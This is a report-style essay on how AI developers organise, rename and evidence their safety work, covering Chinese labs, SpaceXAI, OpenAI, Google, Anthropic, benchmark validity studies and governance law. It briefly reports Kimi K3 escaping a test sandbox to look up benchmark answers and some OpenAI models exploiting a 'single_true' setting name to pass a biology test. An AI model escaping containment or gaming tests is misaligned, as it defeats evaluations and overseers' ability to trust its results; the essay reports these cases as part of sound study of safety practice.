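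CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot seems to have concentrated its censorship on the language that matters most to Chinese regulators.

Passing these tests says little about severe risks, because a model that refuses to discuss politics may still help someone break into a hospital's computers. The evidence on severe risks is much thinner:

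- Moonshot measures its models' hacking ability and has published one careful comparison.
- Zhipu has a Safety Center, according to its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey.
- No Chinese developer was among the twelve companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed in 2025 as having published a frontier safety policy.

Some of the testing happens abroad. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model's hacking abilities by the British and American governments in July 2026. The model was already available as a service, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and a test at that stage can still inform the decision to release them. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

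Proposed rules may give Chinese companies more reason to do these tests themselves. In October 2026, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting the export of AI tools that find security flaws. If the final rules apply to downloadable models, developers will need to know how well their models can hack before they publish the weights. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the proposal, but it must have begun removing the data before the proposal, because the removal affected the model's training.

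### What a developer loses when it releases the weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict who uses it, watch for misuse and improve the safeguards. Baptista explains that the developer is less able to do any of this once other people have the model's files, which it can't recall.

Releasing a model for download limits trust and safety staff more than other safety staff, because they can't read conversations with a downloaded copy, block its answers or close a user's account. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 describes a filter on the company's own service that looks for risky keywords and then has a second model review the conversation. People who run R1 on their own computers have no such filter unless they build one.

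Other kinds of safety work remain partly possible. Red teams can still attack the model, but to address what they find, the developer can only fix the next version or recommend that users update. Interpretability researchers can build a probe that detects misuse, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Societal-impact researchers can no longer study real conversations as Anthropic did in *Values in the Wild*. Alignment training stays in the weights, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can train some of it away.

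Safety work before release is more important for open models because the people who approve the release can't reverse it if the assessment was wrong. Frontier-risk assessors also have to consider what people could get the model to do with better tools and more training. Meta's framework requires an updated preparedness report if the company opens a model it had previously kept closed.

People can download K3.1 Pro, which also explains why Moonshot chose to remove data. Someone who downloads the model could switch off a filter, but to restore the missing knowledge they would have to find suitable material and train the model on it. That is an obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for a well-funded group, and a model that already solves 81% of the tasks may not need the extra training.

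Developers can help the people who run their models add safeguards. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of open models that classify prompts and answers by safety. This moves some trust and safety work to whoever runs the model, including people who have no interest in doing it.

Open weights also have safety benefits. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own software, especially old programs that security experts seldom look at. Moonshot also still controls its own apps, where it offers K3.1 Pro and can use filters and ban accounts as usual.

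### SpaceXAI and its former employees

SpaceXAI has published several versions of its safety rules. xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, covers malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025).

xAI (2025) says in its opening lines that the version from that December complies with California's frontier AI law. xAI (2026) updated the rules again in June and sorted risky behaviour into three groups: vulnerability to abuse such as jailbreaks, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities such as hacking that can be used for good or harm.

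The company has been less consistent about publishing results. Nolan (2025) reported that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. In September 2026, it launched Grok 4.7 and announced record scores on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious biology and hacking requests, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

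At xAI, co-founder Jimmy Ba led both research and safety until he left in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. One of the former employees who spoke to The Verge around then called safety a "dead org" at the company, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. The Decoder's account of the same interviews, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, adds that a former employee claimed Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed to make Grok less restricted.

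Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. He answered criticism about safety by saying that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). His reply leaves unclear whether the company still had a separate safety team and who could stop a launch. Responsible-AI staff at other companies have found that work with no clear owner often doesn't get done.

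In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, Ba, ignored this and rejected the safety measures Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

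Kim is seeking damages and now leads an AI safety nonprofit, and the people who spoke to The Verge were anonymous. Their accounts also conflict on whether Musk was the problem. But they agree that safety staff had little power, and Kim has made his claims in court under his own name.

SpaceXAI testified to New York's city council in October 2026 only after a subpoena, and the council's speaker called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. In December, New Mexico sued Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children and that the company had ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

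### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

The table shows which functions are visible at each developer. "Unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge either way. The last column relies mainly on METR's 2025 list of safety policies and the Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers up to May 2026.

| Developer | Visible functions | Who is responsible | Outputs in 2025 and 2026 | No public evidence |
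|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Frontier risk, red teaming, alignment, security, release review | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Framework, Muse Spark report, safety papers | Number of safety staff |
| SpaceXAI | Frontier risk, safeguards | Jimmy Ba until February 2026; now unclear | Three versions of its framework, test scores for Grok 4.7 | Safety papers; current number of safety staff |
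| Amazon | Frontier risk, red teaming | Nova Responsible AI team runs the tests; final decision unclear | Framework, two severe-risk reports | Number of safety staff |
| Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Frontier safety policy; safety papers |
| DeepSeek | Content compliance, safeguards | Unclear | Safety material in its R1 paper | Frontier safety policy; separate safety papers |
| Alibaba | Content compliance, safeguards | Unclear | Qwen3Guard, three safety papers | Frontier safety policy |
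| Moonshot | Content compliance, data filtering, cyber assessment | Unclear | Hacking comparison for K3.1 Pro | Frontier safety policy |
| Zhipu | Content compliance, technical safety | Safety Center | Survey answers | Frontier safety policy; safety papers |
| Tencent and ByteDance | Content compliance, which the law requires | Unclear | Unclear | Frontier safety policy |

How strongly a company's silence suggests that it lacks a particular safety team depends on how likely it would be to publish the team's work if it had one. Suppose a company is equally likely to have the team or not, and 90% of companies with such a team publish its work. If the company has published nothing, the chance that it has the team falls from 50% to about 9%. If only 10% of companies with such a team publish, the chance falls to about 47%, so the silence is almost no evidence that the team doesn't exist.

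A developer's silence about trust and safety is weak evidence that it does no such work, because investigators have good reasons not to describe their methods. Silence about frontier-risk assessment is stronger evidence of a gap, at least for companies that promised to publish. Mistral and Zhipu both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, promising to publish a safety framework by early 2025. Their absence from METR's 2025 list of published policies is better evidence of a gap than the absence of DeepSeek, which had not signed. Even so, it shows only that METR had not found a policy from them, and either company may have assessed severe risks privately or published a policy since.

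SpaceXAI is the only one of these developers where people who had worked there have said directly that safety work was missing. Their testimony is stronger evidence than silence, but it covers the company only up to early 2026. The later framework and the tests of Grok 4.7 suggest that somebody there now does some of the work, but they don't show how many people do it or what authority they have.

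## What happens to a function when its team is renamed, split or moved?

AI companies often reorganise their safety teams, and news reports tend to focus on who has left. To find out whether the work continues, it helps to pick a specific task, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and see who does it after the reorganisation. OpenAI provides two cases, and Google and Anthropic provide one each.

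### OpenAI's trust and safety division

In 2023, OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams. The division's head, Dave Willner, stepped down that July, and by December the company had given up looking for a successor, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*, a short item on a report by The Information. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely, Preparedness would assess the risks of new models, and Superalignment would work out how to align AI more intelligent than people.

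None of these descriptions mentions finding and stopping people who misuse the product, but OpenAI still does this work. In early 2024 it began publishing reports on the malicious operations it disrupts, and its Intelligence and Investigations team now does the investigating. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a report on "false front" operations and a community safety report, both from October 2026.

The work therefore continued under a name that was not in the 2023 announcement. It is harder to judge whether the work got better or worse, because the public reports began only after the division no longer existed. It is also unclear who ran investigations in the months after Willner left.

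OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power but dissolved the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the promised computing power. OpenAI's Alignment Oversight group now works on much the same problem, but as far as outsiders can tell, the company hasn't made that group a similar public promise.

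### OpenAI's safety teams in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who already led alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain, who had led other safety teams, replaced him as interim head, under Glaese.

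In a memo that Zeff reported on for Wired, Chen said OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that Preparedness still had its own head at that point. OpenAI had hired that head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams.

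An OpenAI spokesperson denied this on 18 August, telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW had published an article based on the Financial Times report without first asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. In both, different senior people are responsible for different risks. Nobody disputes that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower job studying the implications of self-improving AI. No one seems to have been laid off.

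OpenAI disputes that the team no longer exists. The disagreement may be partly about the word "team". The people who do the work may all still be there, which is enough if "team" just means those people. But OpenAI's statement named neither the research leaders nor anyone in charge of Preparedness as a whole, so it doesn't establish that the company still has a team with its own head and staff. When TNW published the denial, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

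Other senior people left at around the same time, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, left in July. A source told Axios that people saw the wider executive departures as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* found no direct evidence that Heidecke left because OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

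### Did the preparedness work continue?

OpenAI's system cards make it possible to check. The company has kept rating its main models in the same three categories:

| Model | Date | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | August 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
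| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

A company could keep publishing ratings while the tests behind them got worse, so the tests need checking too. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reported four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, such as finding the mistake in a failed virology experiment. Its September card for Astra still included all four.

Tests of biological design changed more. OpenAI retired two, reporting their results one last time, and introduced three based on unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model has to predict how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for the new tests.

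OpenAI retired one of the old tests because staff found a flaw in it. The test gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without revealing that only one would. Staff who read the test records discovered that some versions of the model had worked this out from a setting whose name included "single_true". This is reassuring, because finding such a flaw takes people who understand the test and look closely at how a model got its score. However, OpenAI had begun work on the replacements before it started testing Astra, so the September card partly reflects work done under the old arrangement.

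The cyber assessment also shows signs of careful work. Astra broke into a copy of a browser in 29 hours, but experts then found that the copy lacked some of the protections in the official version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. For self-improvement, OpenAI used the same tests as for GPT-5.6 in July, which makes the results before and after the reorganisation easier to compare.

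The later documents are better evidence, because by then the new arrangement had been in place for months. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October for a model aimed at life-science research, lists all three new biological design tests. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, include sections on all three risks. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several biological evaluations that were new to him. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model is given the background to real experiments and estimates how likely each is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

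In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, which was inconvenient for a company trying to sell the model. It was the first model OpenAI had released to reach that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for admitting this but doubted that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

Test results can still change a model. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the outside classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The versions with full safeguards had already refused these requests, so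 the gap probably never put customers at much risk. But someone at OpenAI received the warning and had the model fixed before its release on 17 November.

The committees around this work seem to have survived as well. Astra's system card states that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release the model. It also mentions the Frontier Risk Council's feedback on biological scenarios, so the council has done some work and no longer covers only cyber risk.

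All this is good evidence that OpenAI still assesses severe risks, whatever it calls the people who do so, but weaker evidence about who can act on the results. OpenAI restricted work on Astra about a week after the reported disbanding and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so someone could still slow a model's development or release. But the later system cards don't identify who made the August decision to restrict work.

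### Google's responsibility group

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to Google DeepMind's teams on 5 August. Later that month, DIGITIMES reported that DeepMind's responsibility group, which tests models for weapons risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects, would move to global affairs as part of a reorganisation in early September.

In this case the staff were meant to stay together and only their managers would change. That avoids having to work out who inherited which task, but the people who test the models would no longer work in the same organisation as the people who build them. Some staff objected to the move, while Google argued that it would give them more influence.

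Greater influence would not guarantee access to unreleased models, enough computing power to test them or the freedom to publish. An assurance from Google on any of these would be useful, but evidence from the following months would be more useful, because an assurance is only a statement of intent.

There is little evidence so far about whether the work continued after the move. In October, Google published its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, with a section on biological and chemical weapons, so somebody at the company was still assessing those risks after the planned date of the move. But the report came out only weeks after that date, and much of the testing could have happened while the group was still in DeepMind. Other teams at Google also work on the Frontier Safety Framework and may have done some of the testing.

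The research on psychological effects will be a better test of the team's independence. Outsiders would notice if the weapons assessment disappeared from Google's safety reports, but a study of lonely teenagers has no deadline, so its absence would be harder to notice. If Google publishes several awkward findings about chatbots over the next year, the staff's fears about independence will look exaggerated. If the studies stop, outsiders will struggle to tell whether managers blocked them, the researchers left, or the work takes a long time.

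### Anthropic's teams in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's case is less dramatic. In 2023, its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* named six teams working on safety and related subjects, and said a former British government official was starting a seventh to speed up the company's red teaming of "frontier threats". The table matches these teams with Anthropic's teams in 2026, as its research page and other documents describe them.

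| Team in 2023 | Closest match in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Alignment | Same name |
| Interpretability | Interpretability | Same name |
| Societal Impacts | Societal Impacts | Part of the Anthropic Institute since March 2026 |
| Frontier threats red teaming, then just starting | Frontier Red Team | Shorter name; also part of the Institute since March 2026 |
| Trust & Safety | Safeguards | New name |
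| Security | Unclear | Not among the research teams with published posts |
| Assurance | Unclear | No obvious successor |

Anthropic drew up the two lists for different purposes, so a team's absence from the second doesn't mean the team no longer exists. A security team, for instance, has good reasons to publish little about how it guards a model's weights.

Trust and safety is the clearest example of a function continuing under a different name. Anthropic's research page lists no team called "trust and safety", but Safeguards does that work. The new name may describe the job better, since much of it is now building technical protections.

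An outsider can't tell whether anyone still does the Assurance team's work, because Anthropic's 2023 page gives the team's name without describing its tasks. Assurance usually means checking that a safety claim is true, preferably by people who didn't make the claim. Anthropic's alignment tests and Risk Reports now involve similar work.

A team can change without being renamed. When Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts into the Institute, they kept their names but gained a new leader and a stronger duty to inform the public. Both have continued to publish.

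### One safety team or specialists in every team?

The main argument for placing specialists among the people who build models is that the specialists can notice problems earlier. A biologist who works with the training staff may hear about a new data source before anyone trains on it, while one in a separate department may not see the model until it is finished. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Chen's argument about faster releases also supports this placement, because a separate team that has to catch up with each new model may become a bottleneck that product managers try to avoid.

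The argument for having one team judge all the severe risks is that it makes responsibility clear, so regulators and employees know whom to ask when a judgement turns out to be wrong. The team can also consider how risks combine. For example, a cyber specialist and a monitoring specialist could each find their own results for Astra acceptable, but someone who saw that it had improved at both hacking and evading monitors might not.

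According to TNW, critics of the July reorganisation argue that safety staff who report within research have less power to delay a product than those who report separately. Glaese's job combines research and safety. The European Union's voluntary code rules out that combination for the executive who monitors risk management, but OpenAI may have given the monitoring to someone else.

A company can get most of the benefits of both arrangements if specialists work alongside the builders but one executive, outside research and product development, receives all their findings and can delay a launch. OpenAI says its research leaders report to Jain, which covers the first half of this, but it has not explained how much authority Jain has when Glaese or Altman disagrees with her.

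### Signs that a function survived

Continuing output is the easiest sign to check that a function has survived, but it can reflect work done before the change. A system card may contain tests that a departed team designed, and a paper may appear a year after its authors have left. New tests, or new findings about recent models, are better evidence than another report in the old format.

A function needs a named owner so that other people know whom to warn. A title is not enough if nobody holds the post, and OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post may now be vacant. The number of staff also matters, especially how many still spend most of their time on the task. An engineer who inherits biological testing on top of a full-time job has formally taken over the function but may do very little testing.

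Access to models is the hardest to see from outside. The best public sign of it is a case where testers examined an unreleased model, found a problem and got the developer to fix it, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Function | Named owner | Staff | Access to models | Continuing output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating abuse at OpenAI, since 2023 | Intelligence and Investigations | Number unknown; has advertised specialist jobs | Yes, including users' prompts | Reports up to October 2026 |
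| Assessing severe risks at OpenAI, since July 2026 | Saachi Jain; leaders for each risk not named | Number unknown; no reported layoffs | Yes, before release | Ratings and new tests up to November 2026 |
| Testing for weapons risks at Google, since September 2026 | Unclear | Part of a group of about 90 | Unclear for this group | One report, perhaps based on earlier work |
| Studying chatbots' psychological effects at Google, since September 2026 | Unclear | Part of the same group | Unclear | Too early to judge |
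| Assurance at Anthropic, since 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Impossible to trace by name |

A function can pass all four checks and still get worse. David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before quitting in 2026 after three and a half years at the company. The reports kept appearing, but in October he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule and wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson is one former employee, but he was better placed than almost anyone outside the company to know how much time went into each report.

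## What counts as a safety function, and why do team names mislead?

Anyone who counts a company's safety staff, or checks whether their work survived a reorganisation, first has to decide which work counts as safety. Safety work can be defined by intention, as work meant to reduce harm; by effect, as work that reduces harm below what it would otherwise have been; or, more strictly, by authority, as work that can change a decision about a model. Much of what AI companies do counts as safety work under some of these definitions but not others.

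### Intention, effect and authority

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines the field by intention, so that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The paper rejects the view that safety concerns only catastrophes from future systems, because that would exclude work on bias and privacy. It also rejects the view that safety is a branch of engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work and proposals for laws. Its main practical argument is that a field's boundary affects whose research gets priority and whose advice governments hear, so a narrow boundary can leave some harms neglected.

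A definition by intention is easy to apply when a project has a stated aim. But companies often have several motives for the same work, and staff with excellent intentions may achieve nothing. A definition by effect looks at results instead:

effect of the work = expected harm without it − expected harm with it

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the work, so its effect can only be estimated. The estimate also has to allow for general progress in AI. If the next model would have made half as many medical errors because it was larger, a reliability team can't take credit for the whole improvement.

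Authority to delay a launch is better for measuring how much power safety staff have than for defining a safety function, since a head of sales can also change a launch date. It is still the easiest definition to check from inside a company, because a person either has that authority or doesn't. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would make the group's advice binding.

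The table applies the three definitions to six kinds of work that people disagree about.

| Work | Do staff aim to reduce harm? | Does harm fall further than it would anyway? | Can it change a decision about a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Partly | Depends on who gives the instructions | Changes training, but rarely stops a release |
| Information security | Partly | Yes, if it prevents theft of the weights or contains a dangerous model | Yes, at some companies |
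| Reliability | Sometimes | Only the part that larger models would not have achieved anyway | Sometimes |
| Model welfare | Yes, if harm to models counts | Unknown | Unclear |
| Economic research | Often | Possibly, through later policy | Rarely |
| Lobbying | Depends on the proposal | Depends on the law that results | Mostly affects governments' decisions |

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something nobody wanted, but it also makes the model a better product and more likely to obey criminals. The training counts as safety work when it teaches the model whose instructions to follow and when to refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec is an attempt to set out both.

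Most information security work at an AI company, such as protecting payroll records, is the same as anywhere else. Guarding the model weights is different, because someone who stole them could remove the model's safeguards. Security staff can also have real authority. OpenAI, for example, paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. Guarding the weights meets all three definitions, although few people would look for it in a list of safety teams.

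Model welfare is the study of whether AI models can be harmed and, if so, how to treat them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's summary refers to harms "caused by AI systems", which would exclude model welfare. Their formal definition refers to harms from the development and deployment of AI, which could include harm to the model from training. Whether welfare work counts as safety work therefore depends on a difference in wording that they don't seem to have intended.

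The definition explicitly includes economic harms, so an economist who looks for ways to protect workers from AI is doing safety work. An economist who only measures how fast companies adopt AI probably isn't, even if both work in the same team and neither can delay a model.

Lobbying is the hardest work to classify as safety or not by department, because a lobbyist who wants mandatory safety tests may have the same job title as one who wants an exemption from them. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to align its policy positions with its stated safety commitments, which suggests that the Institute doesn't assume a safety-minded company will lobby for safety.

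Intention is the most practical basis for a headcount because nobody has to predict how much harm the work will prevent. The work's effect matters more, and researchers have tried to measure one part of it.

### The *Safetywashing* study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether models get better scores on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Their method had four steps:

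1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and found the weighted sum that best separated the models. A model's capability score was w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂, where each b is its result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
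3. They tested the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. They compared how the two scores ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means that the order was the same, and −100% means that it was exactly reversed.

Some of the results were:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
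|---|---|---|
| Progress on supervising stronger models, using questions about long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
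| Not seeking power in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability.

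More capable models knew more about ethics but were no less inclined to seek power or agree with the user. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge are more likely to correlate with capability than scores on tests of inclination, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

How a test is scored can also matter. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, also reflects accuracy itself, so a model can improve its score without getting better at judging when it is wrong. In language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a purer measure of calibration error.

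Ren and colleagues use a demanding definition of safety research that is based on effect: the results must be separable from general improvements in capability. They want researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow, and to report how closely each new safety benchmark tracks capability. Their study gives anyone counting safety work reason to be cautious about including improvements that a larger training run would have produced anyway.

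### Objections and later findings

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, raised one of the better objections. Newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so a high correlation could mean that the safety training worked. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusually strong safeguards. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations don't show causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for working out which problems will remain.

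A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have almost no correlation and would measure nothing.

The study is also easy to apply too widely. It exempts tests that diagnose whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and it leaves out areas without established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden backdoors. Some safety work, such as banning a spy's account, doesn't improve any benchmark score. A property that improves with scale may still need attention now, because people rely on today's models.

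Later research supports the general warning but makes the figure of one half look less reliable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of overall model quality. This fits the earlier finding that greater capability doesn't make models more inclined to act well.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks for AI agents, run on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Models' R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a standard knowledge test when safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, but only 0.16 when the score counted just how often a model recognised safe records. The same answers can therefore look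 like a measure of capability or of something else, depending on how they are scored.

They also found a way to get a respectable R-Judge score without any judgement. The official score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores:

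2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, even though all five could somewhat distinguish safe from unsafe records.

Small samples can also mislead. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records in R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks in another benchmark, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

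*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Test format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI, was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the concept they were supposed to measure.

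BBQ, a widely used bias test, includes questions such as whether Maria or John is strong, when the text says only that they go to the gym together. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

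They caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad, because "bias" may cover several separate things. But weak agreement does mean that a safety label is no more reliable on a test than on a team.

### Who owns, monitors and audits a risk?

The three lines model, which Schuett applied to AI companies, and the EU's code of practice both classify safety work without relying on team names or benchmarks.

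In Schuett's version, the first line is the managers of research projects and products, up to the executive in charge of technology or science. The second line is risk managers and lawyers. The third is internal audit, which matters most to the board's part-time members, who otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them.

The main safety functions fit roughly as follows:

| Line | Functions that usually belong there | Exceptions |
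|---|---|---|
| First: owns the risk | Alignment training, safeguards, trust and safety enforcement | Alignment researchers who only assess a model are closer to the second line |
| Second: monitors and challenges | Frontier-risk assessment, responsible-AI reviews, most review committees | Staff who both build a safeguard and judge it are in two lines at once |
| Third: audits both | Internal audit | Outside evaluators such as METR can do similar work but are not part of the company |

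Red teams can work in any of the three lines of defense. A product team may attack its own system to find and fix flaws, a separate group may test whether the product team did so properly, and auditors may commission a red team to find what both groups missed. Basic interpretability research and economic research don't fit any of the lines, because neither involves managing a particular risk or checking how others manage it. The scheme is therefore more useful for identifying who is responsible for a risk than for defining what counts as safety work.

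Staff might not recognise where the table places them. Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. Schuett also thought companies should arguably avoid giving these teams the second line's duties.

The model also has well-known weaknesses. The second line may see only what the first line shows it, or may become too close to the people it is supposed to challenge. When several groups share responsibility, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem.

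The four responsibilities in the EU's code of practice closely match this scheme. Oversight corresponds to the board's role, ownership to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the third. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain that companies must document who is responsible for assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets companies choose whether employees or outsiders provide the assurance.

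### What the laws require

Companies can follow the code to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can also comply in other ways, so the law doesn't require them to adopt the code's four responsibilities.

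California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework. The law lets each company decide which people or committees do the governing.

New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to designate senior compliance staff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that replaced this duty with a framework like California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance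 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department could still ask for more detail about who is responsible.

California and New York therefore make companies describe their internal governance without prescribing a structure. Only the EU's code names separate responsibilities, including assurance.

### The thinnest line

The third line is the least developed, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most companies also scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic, which scored 75%, was the only one to describe such a post in detail.

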